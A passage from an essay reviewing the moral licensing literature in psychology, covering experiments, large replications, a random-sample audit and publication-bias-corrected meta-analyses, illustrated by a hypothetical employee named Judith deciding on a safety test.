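The effect of a good deed may also depend on whether people see it as progress towards a goal or as commitment to it. A student who sees an evening of study as progress towards a good grade may feel free to go out, but she may study more if she sees it as a sign of how much she wants the grade. Susewind and Hoelzl tested this idea in 2014. In one experiment, they had participants focus on their progress towards sustainable living and then asked about their intentions to help others. In another, participants divided six euros with a stranger after making progress on a task that benefited other people. Blanken and colleagues estimated the licensing effect at 0.38 in the first experiment, from a comparison of 84 people, and 0.44 in the second, from a comparison of 62.

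None of these results is strong. Neither of Susewind and Hoelzl's two effects would be statistically significant alone, nor would the effects of recent deeds in Conway and Peetz's first two studies (0.33 among 51 people and 0.58 among 39). The evidence for both conditions therefore comes more from contrasts, such as recent against distant deeds, than from clear licensing in either one. Mullen and Monin found this to be typical. Many studies reported that some condition changed the effect of a good deed, but almost none showed both significant licensing under one condition and significant consistency under the other.

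A person's prior commitment to a cause may also matter. In 2009 Effron, Cameron and Monin let Democrats express support for either Barack Obama or John Kerry, then divide money between an organisation serving a white community and one serving a Black community. Endorsing Obama led participants who scored higher on a measure of prejudice to give more to the organisation serving the white community. Those who scored lower gave slightly more to the other organisation after endorsing him, though that result was only marginally significant. If commitment to safety works like commitment to racial equality, the insiders who care most about safety would be the least likely to license themselves.

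The remaining condition is how much the person sacrifices to do the deed. A deed that requires no sacrifice reveals little about her, because she could easily do it without meaning it. Ferguson and colleagues note that in foot-in-the-door studies, larger first requests have produced more consistency than smaller ones. They report that Effron and Conway likewise expect deeds that require sacrifice to lead to consistency, and deeds that require none to lead to licensing. Many licensing experiments use deeds that take almost no effort, such as imagining an afternoon of volunteering, whereas Judith spent months arguing for her rule.

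These conditions give conflicting predictions for Judith. Her win was costly and she cares about safety, which should make her consistent. But the win was also recent and concrete, and if she lists it as an achievement in her annual review, she may come to see it as progress, which should license her to compromise. If she refused the short test, a psychologist could explain that by the cost of her win, and if she agreed to it, by how recent the win was, so the theory doesn't predict which she will do.

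This problem already affects the experiments. Ferguson and colleagues describe three teams that asked people to write about themselves using positive moral words. Aquino and colleagues found this made people behave better, Sachdeva and colleagues found it made them give less to charity, and Blanken and colleagues found no effect.

Effron and Conway propose that a good deed leads to consistency when it signals that morality is central to who the person is, and to licensing when it does not. This rule can be tested only if researchers decide which deeds send that signal before they see how people behave. When Ferguson and colleagues sorted existing experiments by this and other proposed conditions, the results did not fit current theories well. To apply the rule to Judith, someone would have to decide before she answers whether what she sacrificed to win matters more than how recently she won.

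## Do the experiments replicate?

Effron and Conway reviewed the research in 2015 and judged licensing "reliable, though modestly sized". Most of the large replications came later, and most of them found no licensing. A few found consistency instead. The main exception, a replication of Monin and Miller's first experiment, found an effect in the direction of licensing, but a much smaller one than in the 2001 original.

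### Monin and Miller's experiments

In autumn 2014, twenty university laboratories in the United States and Canada ran the same ten studies for Many Labs 3, and the organisers added an online sample. Ebersole and colleagues mainly wanted to learn whether results depend on when in the semester students take part. One of the ten studies was Monin and Miller's first experiment, with the sexist statements and the cement job. Monin was one of the researchers who advised on the design.

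Among the 3,134 participants, those who judged the "most" statements averaged 4.44 on the seven-point scale, and those who judged the "some" statements averaged 4.31. The gap of 0.13 points is 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.08 to 0.22. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand tries, but the gap is small, equivalent to about one person in eight answering one point higher.

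Men and women responded alike this time, so the effect among men fell from 0.87 standard deviations in 2001 to roughly a sixth of that. For both sexes together, the effect fell less steeply, from 0.5 points to 0.13. The "some" group averaged 4.3 in both experiments, so the change came from the people with the stronger credentials.

Ebersole and colleagues also left out the third group, which judged no statements. Without that baseline, their effect of 0.15 could come from licensing in the "most" group, compensation in the "some" group, or both.

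Results also varied between laboratories. Macrì-Demartino, Egidi and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture priors for replication studies*, picked out three to illustrate the spread. Converted to standard deviations, the effect was about 0.6 at the University of Toronto, 0.5 at Montana State and −0.4 at Ashland, where people with the stronger credentials favoured a man less. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.4 either way, so much of this spread is noise, although Macrì-Demartino and colleagues see signs that the sites varied by more than noise would explain. A researcher working at only one site could have reported a successful replication (at Toronto) or the reverse effect (at Ashland).

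The second large replication is *Licensing via Credentials*, a registered report by Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024). They repeated Monin and Miller's second experiment, in which people first choose the best of five job applicants. After exclusions they had 932 American adults, about two-thirds of them in groups that copied the original design. The table compares both replications with the originals. The intervals in the first two rows are calculated from the published statistics.

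| Study | First task | Later question | Participants compared | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monin and Miller, Study 1 (men only) | Judging sexist statements | Cement job | 56 | 0.87 | 0.32 to 1.42 |
| Ebersole and colleagues | Judging sexist statements | Cement job | 3,134 | 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| Monin and Miller, Study 2 | Choosing a female or Black star applicant | Cement or police job | 132 | 0.44 | 0.09 to 0.79 |
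| Xiao and colleagues | Choosing a female star applicant | Cement job | about 310 | −0.38 | −0.61 to −0.14 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Choosing a Black star applicant | Police job | about 310 | 0.08 | −0.14 to 0.30 |

There was no clear effect for the police job. For the cement job there was a clear effect, but it was moral consistency, the opposite of licensing. People who had just seen a woman as the star applicant favoured a man less than the controls did. People who had seen a Black star applicant answered the cement question just as the controls did, so only a record on gender affected answers about gender.

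Participants rated a preference for women or Black candidates as more prejudiced than neutrality, which supports the earlier doubts about the scale. But leaving out the 58 people who expressed such a preference hardly changed the results.

### Can one replication succeed and the other fail?

The Many Labs 3 replication failed on its planned test but succeeded on the test that matters for the theory. Ebersole and colleagues had planned to test whether credentials affect men more than women, as they had in 2001, and found no sign of this difference. They added the successful test, of the overall effect, only after seeing the pooled results. In *Be careful what you wish for*, Monin questions the choice of target, because the theory had predicted only the overall effect.

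Researchers have summarised the replication record differently. Donnelly counts Many Labs 3 as a successful replication with a smaller effect. The organisation FORRT keeps a public atlas of replications, which omits Many Labs 3, the most favourable large study. The atlas lists only one attempt to replicate Monin and Miller, by Xiao and colleagues, and records it as failed.

Sample size also affects whether a replication finds an effect. With more than 3,000 people, Ebersole and colleagues could detect an effect of 0.15, but only 14% of their individual samples showed a significant one. Xiao and colleagues planned their study to detect an effect of 0.25. If the true effect were 0.15 for both jobs, a study of that size would detect it slightly less than half the time. Their estimate for the police job is compatible with 0.15, so that half of the study doesn't contradict Ebersole and colleagues'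 result.

The cement result contradicts it if having a woman as the star applicant gives people the same kind of credential as having a chance to reject sexist statements. Both studies used the same later question, but people with credentials favoured a man slightly more in one study and clearly less in the other.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment online instead of on paper in a laboratory, and with adults of all ages instead of Princeton students. They also used new photographs, removed the numbers from the answer scale and added questions to check that people had understood the scenario. None of these changes seems likely to reverse an effect.

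At least on this measure, the participants without credentials were more biased than the controls had been in 2001. They favoured a man for the cement job more strongly (5.1 against about 4.5), and a white officer more strongly too (4.6 against about 4.2). So although Americans may have become less prejudiced since 2001, these results don't suggest that there was less bias for credentials to bring out.

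Štěpán Bahník, who reviewed the study, offered a better explanation, published with the reviews in Chambers (2024), *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*. Participants in 2001 may have felt that they were choosing the star applicant despite her sex, while those twenty years later may have felt that they were choosing her because of it. Someone who suspects that she favoured a woman because of her sex might then insist that gender should play no part in the cement job. The choices fit this explanation. When the star was a woman, 86% of participants chose her, and when he was a Black man, 83% chose him, but only 75% chose an otherwise identical white man. However, Bahník proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and Xiao and colleagues had no data that could test it.

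Another possibility is that choosing the star never gave anyone a credential. When asked at the end, participants did say that hiring the Black star made a person less likely to be racist, but they may not have thought about this until then. If choosing the star gave no credential in 2001 either, the original result was probably a false positive.

### Other well-known experiments

In another influential experiment, Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) reported that people who wrote about themselves using positive words gave less to charity. In a second experiment, they cooperated less. Both experiments had only 14 to 17 people per group. Compared with the neutral group, the licensing effects were 0.62 and 0.59, but the confidence intervals ran from about −0.1 to 1.3, so neither effect was significant by itself.

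*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports three replications by Blanken, van de Ven, Zeelenberg and colleagues. In the first, 105 Dutch students did the writing task and then said how much they would pledge to a good cause. In the second, 150 students imagined running a factory and said how often they would operate its costly pollution filters, given that all their competitors had agreed to operate theirs 60% of the time. The third put both questions to 940 Americans online. In all three, the people who wrote positively about themselves were no less generous or cooperative than the neutral group. Blanken and colleagues then pooled the replications with the two original experiments and found an effect of 0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.35.

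The third study deserves the most weight because it had more than 300 people per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.31 almost every time. The first two had only 35 to 50 per group. They had a 95% chance of detecting effects as large as those Sachdeva and colleagues reported, but would have detected an effect of 0.31 only about a quarter to a third of the time.

Blanken and colleagues also found that between 44% and 56% of participants in each study did the writing task incorrectly, either writing about someone else or using the words to deny that they had the trait. A person who writes "I am neither caring nor compassionate" is unlikely to have earned moral credit. There was still no licensing among those who followed the instructions, although comparing only those people weakens the random assignment.

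Mazar and Zhong's finding that green shoppers cheat more also failed to replicate. According to Xiao and colleagues, Urban and colleagues ran a looser version and very close copies of the experiment in 2019, and people who had bought green products were not more likely to cheat. This removes much of the best-known experimental support for moral credits.

Urban's group later tested licensing within environmental behaviour, in *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain* (2021). In a preregistered online experiment with 1,765 people, those who recalled their past environmental behaviour were no less willing to support a green energy policy or to act in environmentally friendly ways. How much they cared about the environment made no difference. As in Judith's case, the good deed and the later decision concerned the same cause.

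Other attempts have been smaller or have departed further from the originals. Xiao and colleagues report that Giurge and colleagues tested an idea close to the earlier finding about endorsing Obama. Democrats who had endorsed a woman over male candidates did not go on to favour men for a stereotypically masculine job. In a student project with 448 adults online, Gwiazda (2023) did not reproduce Khan and Dhar's effect of imagined volunteering. This is weak evidence against the effect because Gwiazda had added a task that changed people's mood.

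In 2020, Rotella and Barclay reported that they had failed to replicate Conway and Peetz's finding about donations. Another team later repeated work from Rotella and Barclay's paper as part of a much larger project and found significant consistency.

### A random sample of the literature

If researchers choose to replicate studies they already doubt, the failures can make a field look worse than it is. Donnelly and a large team avoided this by choosing studies at random, in what they call an empirical audit. They presented the results in a 2024 slide deck. No paper or preprint has turned up since, so peer reviewers may not have checked the figures.

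The team began with 224 articles that had appeared in Blanken and colleagues' meta-analysis or in Mullen and Monin's review, or had cited the meta-analysis. Two people read each article, looking for experiments that tried to produce licensing and could be run online. They found about 110 such experiments in 53 papers, put the papers in random order, and picked one experiment at random where a paper had several.

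Twenty-two doctoral students in a seminar at Berkeley then each repeated one study. They registered their methods and analyses in advance, asked the original researchers for any materials that were not public, and recruited 2.5 times as many participants as the original study had. A second student tested each survey and checked the analysis. The team set one study aside because the meaning of its materials had changed over time. Some of the remaining studies had tested whether licensing appears under one condition but not another. The team counted each of those conditions as a separate finding, for a total of 25.

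In the original studies, 73% of the findings showed licensing, 4% showed consistency and 24% showed nothing significant. In the replications, 8% showed licensing, 20% showed consistency and 72% showed nothing. Donnelly also reports how many findings came out the same way both times, and from these counts we can work out what happened to each kind:

| Original result | Findings | Licensing on repetition | Consistency on repetition | Nothing on repetition |
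|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 18 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Consistency | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 2 | 5 | 18 |

Two of the eighteen original licensing findings replicated, one of them with only marginal significance. The clear replication was of a 2020 study by Berger and colleagues, in which people reported their income less honestly after earning it on a platform with a social purpose. The marginal one was of Greene and Low's work on whether recalling good deeds makes people more dishonest. Both studies measured dishonesty, but two results are too few to show that licensing is specific to dishonesty.

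Two successes are about what chance would produce. If licensing did not exist, 25 tests at the usual threshold would still yield at least one significant licensing result nearly half the time. The five findings of consistency are harder to attribute to chance. If the tests were independent, chance would produce that many in fewer than one in a thousand such audits. The tests were not fully independent, since two of the five findings came from Rotella and Barclay's paper. The other three came from another experiment on charitable giving and two on environmental behaviour. This sample therefore gives better evidence that good deeds encourage further good behaviour than that they license bad behaviour.

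### Were the replications large enough?

The original studies were mostly too small. The median study had a 59% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it reported, and only a quarter reached the customary 80%. A 59% chance corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, just under the 0.05 threshold for significance. When many published results lie so close to the threshold, some probably crossed it by luck or through a convenient choice of analysis.

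With 2.5 times the sample, that 59% rises to about 93%. If the published effect sizes had been accurate, nearly all eighteen licensing findings should have replicated. Sixteen did not, so the published effects must, on the whole, have been far too large.

Most of the eighteen null results are weak evidence against a tiny effect, such as the 0.15 in Many Labs 3. The median original study had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size that the replication found. Even with 2.5 times as many people, that chance is only about 21%.

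In 64% of cases, the replication found an effect in the same direction as the original, counting effects that were not significant. If the originals had been pure noise, we would expect about half to match, and 64% or more would match about one time in nine. This is weak evidence that some of the original effects were real, and some of it comes from findings that were not about licensing.

Donnelly accepts that licensing may be real but smaller than the first studies suggested, and that many of those studies may instead have been false positives. Either way, a significant licensing result from a small study is poor evidence that the effect will appear again.

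### Old materials and missing audiences

Defenders of the original findings can reply that the materials have aged. Donnelly cites statements about racial attitudes written in 2011, which people may read differently a decade later. Bahník explains the cement result in a similar way. This argument is plausible for experiments on prejudice, where norms have changed and participants may recognise what the researcher is testing.

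Change over time is a much less plausible explanation for the other failed replications. Asking people to recall a time they helped someone and then asking them for a donation should work about as well now as in 2010. Several of the studies in the audit were first published between 2017 and 2020. Blanken and colleagues repeated Sachdeva's experiments only five years after the originals appeared.

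A more serious reply is that the replications lacked an audience. The audit ran entirely online and left out every study that needed people to meet in person, and Xiao and colleagues also tested participants online. If people license themselves mainly when others are watching, as Rotella and colleagues conclude from their synthesis, the effect was least likely to appear under these conditions.

Xiao and colleagues accept that an in-person study would have been better, but they doubt that the lack of an audience explains their results. They argue that it could account for an absence of licensing or for consistency, but not easily for one result with the police job and the other with the cement job. They also measured how much each participant cared about reputation in general. If licences work by protecting a reputation, credentials should have had more effect on people who care about theirs,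 but they found no sign of this. However, even people who care a great deal about their reputation may relax in an anonymous survey.

The laboratory replications do not settle the matter either, because neither team compared participants who were observed with participants who were not. Blanken and colleagues ran their first two studies in person, but the samples were small and participants sat at separate desks or in cubicles. In Many Labs 3, most participants came to a laboratory and answered on a computer.

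This gap matters for Judith, whose manager and colleagues know about her win and will see whether she accepts the short test. A large replication in which the same person watches both the good deed and the later choice would be more relevant to her case than any of these. Donnelly recommends that researchers establish one demonstration of licensing that works reliably before they extend the idea to new settings.

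## What do the meta-analyses show once publication bias is corrected?

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average. Researchers have published five on moral licensing since 2015. Before correction for publication bias, the averages are all in the direction of licensing, ranging from 0.11 to 0.32 standard deviations. Correction lowers the average to between zero and 0.18.

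Blanken and colleagues produced the first of the five meta-analyses. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017), in *Moral licensing: a culture-moderated meta-analysis*, added more studies and asked whether the effect differs by region. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected and reanalysed the same data. Ferguson and colleagues included a much wider range of studies, and Rotella and colleagues sorted experiments by whether anyone could see what the participants did.

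| Synthesis | Effects combined | People | Average before correction | Treatment of publication bias | What the effect varied with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanken and colleagues | 91 | 7,397 | 0.31 | Found signs of bias and estimated that 21 studies were missing | Publication status |
| Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch | 106 | About 9,400, some counted repeatedly | 0.32 | Fail-safe N of 4,531 | Region, type of control group |
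| Kuper and Bott | 76 | No total given | 0.27 | Corrected to −0.05 or 0.18, depending on the method | Region |
| Ferguson and colleagues | 217 | 31,242 | 0.25 where the second act was a bad one | No corrected figure in the abstract | Whether the second act was good or bad |
| Rotella and colleagues | 155, from 115 experiments | 21,770 | 0.21 | Corrected to about zero overall, and to 0.51 under observation | Observation |

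### Why small studies inflate an average

The comparisons in Blanken and colleagues' meta-analysis averaged 81 participants, or about 40 per group. If the true effect is 0.31, a study of that size has roughly a 29% chance of producing a significant result (its statistical power). Reaching the customary 80% takes about 160 people per group, or about 700 per group if the true effect is 0.15, the figure from Many Labs 3.

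Publication bias turns this low power into an inflated average. With about 40 people per group, the standard error of d is 0.22, and an effect must reach about 0.43 (1.96 standard errors) to count as significant. So a study that measured a true effect of 0.31 exactly right would still fail the test. Only studies in which chance has pushed the effect upwards can pass it:

| True effect | Chance of a significant licensing result | Average effect among the significant results |
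|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.52 |
| 0.15 | 10% | 0.54 |
| 0.31 | 29% | 0.57 |

Anyone who reads only the significant results of studies this small will see an average effect of just over half a standard deviation, whether or not licensing exists.

Selective reporting can greatly inflate the average effect even when some nonsignificant results are reported. Suppose the true effect is 0.15, and researchers report every significant licensing result but only one in eight of the others. The reported results then average 0.31, the same as Blanken and colleagues' estimate. An average of 0.31 is therefore compatible with a true effect about half that size, though this doesn't prove that the true effect is 0.15.

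Blanken and colleagues tried to limit the problem by collecting unpublished work, which provided 34 of their 91 comparisons. However, 20 of these came from their own team, so they may not resemble other laboratories' unpublished results. The published comparisons had an average effect of 0.43. In Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch's data, published effects averaged 0.49 and unpublished ones 0.09. In Rotella and colleagues' newer collection, the averages were 0.26 and 0.02. Some studies may have stayed unpublished because they were badly done, which could explain part of this gap.

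Blanken and colleagues also made a funnel plot, which graphed the effect in each of the 57 published comparisons against its standard error. Large studies should cluster near the true effect, and small ones should scatter widely and evenly on both sides of it. Here, most of the small studies lay on the side of large effects. A regression showed that this asymmetry was far greater than chance would produce, and Blanken and colleagues estimated that 21 studies were missing from the other side.

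Their method of averaging gave small studies considerable weight. They used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies. A very large study then provides little information about settings other than its own, so it doesn't dominate the average. Under this model, an experiment with 567 people counts only about 1.6 times as much as one with 81. Their estimates also imply that true effects vary around a mean of 0.31 with a standard deviation of about 0.24, so even without any correction for bias, a good deed would lead to consistency rather than licensing in about one setting in ten.

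### Two corrections and two answers

Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch checked for publication bias with a fail-safe N, the number of unseen null results that would make the average effect non-significant. They calculated that it would take 4,531 and concluded that their result was robust. Kuper and Bott explain that this number is misleading because the calculation assumes that the unseen studies average zero. If licensing does not exist and journals publish the studies that happened to favour it, the unpublished studies will average less than zero, and far fewer of them would be needed to cancel out the published ones. A fail-safe N also concerns only whether an effect differs from zero, not how large it is.

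Before correcting for bias, Kuper and Bott compared the two earlier datasets and found mistakes in both. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch had entered Mazar and Zhong's finding about green shoppers twice, at 3.2 and 3.5 standard deviations. The correct figure was 0.53. The error arose because the original article had labelled standard errors as standard deviations. Blanken and colleagues had entered *Doing good leads to more good* as a licensing effect of 0.41, when it had found a consistency effect of that size. They had also reversed the direction of the results from their own three replications. Kuper and Bott fixed these errors, merged results that came from the same participants, and left out studies that had not measured licensing by a person's own deeds. These changes reduced the average effect to 0.27.

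They then applied two corrections, which look for different traces of publication bias.

PET-PEESE uses the pattern in the funnel plot. The analyst fits a straight line through the effects, with the standard error on the horizontal axis. If small studies report larger effects, the line slopes upwards. The analyst follows it back to a standard error of zero, where an infinitely large study would lie, and reads off the effect at that point as the corrected estimate. If that estimate differs significantly from zero, the analyst fits the line again with the squared standard error, which gives a less biased answer when a real effect exists. Kuper and Bott's line was

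predicted effect = −0.05 + 1.36 × standard error

The model predicts an effect of about 0.25 for a study with 81 participants and −0.05 for an infinitely large study (95% interval from −0.26 to 0.16). Because the estimate for an infinitely large study did not differ significantly from zero, the second step was unnecessary.

Many Labs 3 was not in the dataset, so we can use it to test the PET-PEESE line. At that replication's standard error of about 0.036, the line predicts an effect of almost exactly zero, but the replication found 0.15. This isn't a serious contradiction, because the replication lacked a neutral control group and 0.15 is just inside the interval for the corrected estimate. Still, it suggests that PET-PEESE may have corrected too much.

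A slope can also appear without any bias if researchers correctly expect a large effect and recruit fewer people to study it, because small studies will then show larger effects. Kuper and Bott think this unlikely because nobody knew which conditions made licensing stronger. The slope also remained after they allowed for region and type of control group. They concede that PET-PEESE can underestimate a real effect, especially if researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that worked.

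The other correction, a selection model, uses the significance threshold. Kuper and Bott's version has three unknowns: the average true effect, the spread of true effects, and the probability that a non-significant study is published. The analyst finds the combination of values that makes the results in the dataset most probable. If there are fewer non-significant results than the spread of effects would predict, the best-fitting probability of publication will be low. If it is one in four, for example, each non-significant study in the dataset represents roughly four that researchers ran, which lowers the estimated average effect.

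This gave a corrected effect of 0.18, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.29. The evidence of bias was also weaker than with PET-PEESE. Adding publication bias to the model improved its fit, but chance alone would produce an improvement that large about 6.5% of the time.

The corrected effect depends on the p-value at which analysts assume studies become easier to publish. Kuper and Bott first assumed the usual two-tailed threshold of 0.05. But some licensing researchers had used one-tailed tests, which are easier to pass, and others had treated results just short of significance as support. When Kuper and Bott moved the threshold to two-tailed p-values between 0.10 and 0.30, the corrected effect dropped to about 0.05 or less, and the model fitted the data better. They had not planned this analysis and advise caution about it.

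Another weakness of the selection model was that Kuper and Bott averaged the outcomes when a study measured several, although the original researchers may have published the study because one outcome was significant. In simulations, such averaging left the corrected estimate too high, by more than 0.10 in the worst case.

So PET-PEESE may correct too much here and the selection model too little. Their intervals overlap between 0.06 and 0.16, a range that includes the result of Many Labs 3. If the true effect lies in that range, a person with a licence would behave worse than a person without one in at most about 55% of randomly drawn pairs, compared with 59% at Blanken and colleagues' estimate of 0.31. Even at the higher corrected estimate of 0.18, Kuper and Bott calculate that an experiment needs at least 766 participants for 80% power with a one-tailed test.

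### Which studies belong in the average?

These corrections cannot fix a bias in how the analysts chose studies. Blanken and colleagues generally left out experimental conditions in which the original researchers had not predicted licensing. For example, they included Conway and Peetz's participants who recalled a recent good deed but not those who recalled a distant one. Ferguson and colleagues object that this rule, which Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch also followed, relies on each author's predictions rather than on the experiment itself. It also removes many of the studies most likely to find consistency, because researchers who expect consistency rarely describe their work as licensing research.

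Psychologists have no agreed theory of when licensing should occur, so excluding a condition because its authors expected no licensing comes close to selecting studies by their results. The rule would be defensible if such a theory existed.

Ferguson and colleagues included any two-task experiment that began with a good deed, whatever the researchers had predicted. They found reliable licensing only where the second act was a bad one, such as cheating, with an average effect of 0.25. A prior good deed did not reliably reduce good behaviour, such as giving to charity. In foot-in-the-door experiments with requests for help, people showed consistency, with an effect of −0.44 (interval −0.59 to −0.29). Rotella and colleagues report that the average in Ferguson and colleagues' data is 0.11 without the foot-in-the-door studies.

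The abstract gives an interval of 0.16 to 0.44 around the estimate of 0.25. Such intervals are usually symmetrical, and a symmetrical one with the same upper limit would start at 0.06, so one of the printed figures may be wrong. If the lower limit is really 0.06, the evidence for licensing of bad acts is weaker than the printed interval suggests.

Ferguson and colleagues' result gives some reason to expect licensing if Judith signs an approval for the two-week test, but little if she merely fails to speak up against it. However, they compared different experiments, which varied in many other ways.

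### Does licensing depend on culture?

Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch reported an average licensing effect of 0.51 in North America, 0.24 in Western Europe and −0.37 in South-East Asia, where the negative figure indicates consistency rather than licensing. They had expected more licensing in countries where people treat moral questions as central to their identity. To show that countries differ in this, they cited surveys in which 13% of Germans, 40% of Americans and 57% of Thais called religion very important in their lives. By that reasoning, Thailand should have shown the most licensing, but it showed consistency.

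The Asian result is also based on little evidence. All five effects came from the same 111 people in Thailand, whose answers to five questions Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch had counted as five studies. When Kuper and Bott merged them, the result fell just short of statistical significance. The North American average was high partly because of the two mistaken entries for Mazar and Zhong.

Kuper and Bott still found a difference between North America and Europe, but its direction depended on the correction. The selection model gave 0.31 for North America and 0.11 for Europe, whereas PET-PEESE gave −0.13 and 0.10. Rotella and colleagues, who had more studies, found no significant difference between the two regions. Their seven Asian effects again averaged −0.36, but they advise against interpreting this as cultural, because laboratories in one country often share methods as well as participants.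 Testing whether culture matters would require running the same procedure in several countries.

### What happens when somebody is watching?

Rotella and colleagues favour the reputation explanation. They argue that building a good reputation takes more effort than keeping one, so a person who has already shown an observer that she is good can keep her reputation while doing slightly less than someone who still has to establish one.

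Two coders rated how closely participants were observed in each experiment, and their ratings agreed closely. They classed participants who were alone or online as unobserved, those in a shared classroom or laboratory as partly observed, and those who answered directly to an experimenter as explicitly observed. Because some papers gave too little detail, only 119 of the 155 effects could be classified.

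Before correcting for publication bias, Rotella and colleagues found an average effect of 0.13 for unobserved participants, 0.27 for partly observed ones and 0.65 for explicitly observed ones. As they had predicted in their preregistration, the effect was significantly larger for explicitly observed participants than for unobserved ones.

To correct for bias, they used Bayesian model averaging, which avoids having to choose between methods such as PET-PEESE and a selection model. It works in four steps:

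1. The analyst sets up 36 models of how the results could have come about. Half include a licensing or consistency effect and half do not. Half allow the true effect to vary between studies and half do not. Each of these four combinations comes in nine versions, one without publication bias and eight with different forms of it, including PET, PEESE and six selection models.
2. The analyst assigns each model a starting probability. Rotella and colleagues gave the models with an effect and the models without one an equal chance overall.
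3. The analyst calculates how probable the actual results would be under each model, and raises or lowers its probability accordingly.
4. The analyst averages the estimates from all the models, weighted by their new probabilities.

A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence by comparing how probable the results are if there is an effect with how probable they are if there is none. A Bayes factor of 9 means that the results are nine times as probable if the effect exists, and a factor of 1/9 means that they are nine times as probable if it does not.

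For explicitly observed participants, the corrected effect was 0.51, with a Bayes factor of 9.14. If an effect and no effect are assumed equally likely beforehand, the probability of an effect is then about 90%. The interval, 0.00 to 0.79, includes zero because the models with no effect have the remaining 10% of the probability. For unobserved participants, the corrected effect was about zero.

Rotella and colleagues report two different Bayes factors for moral licensing when participants are unobserved. The abstract and the table of Bayesian results give 0.11, but the text of the results section gives 0.36. The same table puts the probability of an effect at 0.26, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35, close to the figure in the text. A factor of 0.11 means the results are nine times more probable if there is no effect, which Rotella and colleagues class as moderate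 evidence against one. A factor of 0.36 means they are less than three times more probable, which counts as weak evidence. Further analyses with other starting assumptions gave factors between 0.04 and 0.23, so the evidence is against unobserved licensing in every analysis, but its strength is unclear.

The figures for all the experiments combined also differ between the text and the table. The text gives a corrected effect of −0.08 and a Bayes factor of 1.37, while the table gives −0.02 and 0.46. Both estimates are close to zero, and neither Bayes factor is strong evidence for or against an effect.

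### Online studies and ambiguous acts

Rotella and colleagues expected people in a laboratory to feel more observed than people at home, even when nobody was looking at their answers. Before correction, the average effect was 0.30 in experiments done in person. In online experiments it was 0.09 according to the table, or 0.07 according to the text, and neither figure differed significantly from zero. A similar gap appeared among unobserved participants, with effects of 0.25 in person and 0.06 online, but the difference narrowly missed significance and the comparison was not preregistered.

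This supports the objection that online replications lacked an audience. Sample size does not explain the gap, because the in-person experiments were larger on average. But once Rotella and colleagues controlled for explicit observation and publication status, a study's location no longer predicted its effect. In 2022 Bahník and Vranka reported no evidence of licensing even in a laboratory task, in which participants could take bribes.

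Rotella and colleagues also tested whether people license themselves more when the later act is ambiguous, as the moral credentials account predicts. Coders rated the ambiguity of each outcome on a four-point scale. They rated cheating for money as hardly ambiguous, giving to charity as somewhat ambiguous, faking illness to attend a concert as moderately ambiguous, and choosing a white candidate over an equally qualified Black one as highly ambiguous. The average effects, from least to most ambiguous, were 0.18, 0.15, 0.13 and 0.27, and the differences could be due to chance.

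This counts only mildly against the credentials account, because the most ambiguous acts did show the largest effect, and because coders judged ambiguity from descriptions, whereas the account concerns how the act looks to the person doing it. The results across domains count against it more. The account predicts no licensing there, but effects were about as large (0.23) as within one domain (0.17). That pattern fits moral credits better, though neither average is corrected for publication bias.

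The effect did not differ significantly by type of good deed, but it averaged 0.26 among people who had actually done something good and 0.01 among people who had only written about themselves with moral words. So the failure to replicate Sachdeva and colleagues' writing experiments may be weak evidence about whether real good deeds have a licensing effect. The effect also did not clearly differ between later choices that involved real money and hypothetical ones.

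### Can eleven effects show that licensing is real but social?

The result for explicit observation comes from 11 effects and 546 people, or about 50 people per effect. Rotella and colleagues reply that methodologists often recommend a minimum of two to ten effects, that these 11 are consistent with one another, and that the finding held up in many analyses. The evidence still favoured licensing in five of six Bayesian analyses with other starting assumptions.

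The analyses all draw on the same few experiments, so having many of them provides limited reassurance. The six alternative Bayesian estimates ranged from 0.22 to 0.47, all below the main estimate of 0.51. Agreement between the studies isn't strong evidence either. If only significant results get published, small studies will report similarly large effects, because smaller effects wouldn't have reached significance.

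Sample size is a more specific worry, since the experiments with the closest observation were also the smallest. Kuper and Bott's PET-PEESE line gives a rough idea of how large an effect to expect from a study's size alone:

| Observation | Effects | People per effect | Average effect before correction | Effect predicted from size alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 219 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Some or unclear | 38 | 83 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
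| Explicit | 11 | 50 | 0.65 | 0.34 |

Sample size alone accounts almost exactly for the difference between no observation and some observation. It accounts for only about half of the effect under explicit observation, leaving 0.31 unexplained. The calculation is crude because it uses average sample sizes and a line fitted to an older, overlapping set of studies. But it suggests that sample size may explain much of the steady rise across the three groups, which would make the rise weaker evidence for the reputation explanation than it appears. Rotella and colleagues' regression controlled for publication status and location but not sample size.

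Publication bias would have to be extreme to explain the whole result. If the true effect were 0.15 and researchers reported only significant results, the reported effects from studies with 25 people per group would average about 0.68, close to the 0.65 in the data. But only about 8% of such studies would reach significance, so for every 11 significant results there would be more than 130 nonsignificant ones. It is hard to believe that psychologists ran that many face-to-face experiments and never reported them. It seems more likely that the effect is real but that selective reporting and flexible analysis have enlarged it.

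A Bayes factor of 9.14 supports different conclusions depending on what someone believed beforehand. A person who thought there was a 50% chance that licensing occurs under observation would now put it at 90%. A sceptic might have started at 10% because of the many failed replications, and would now be at about 50%.

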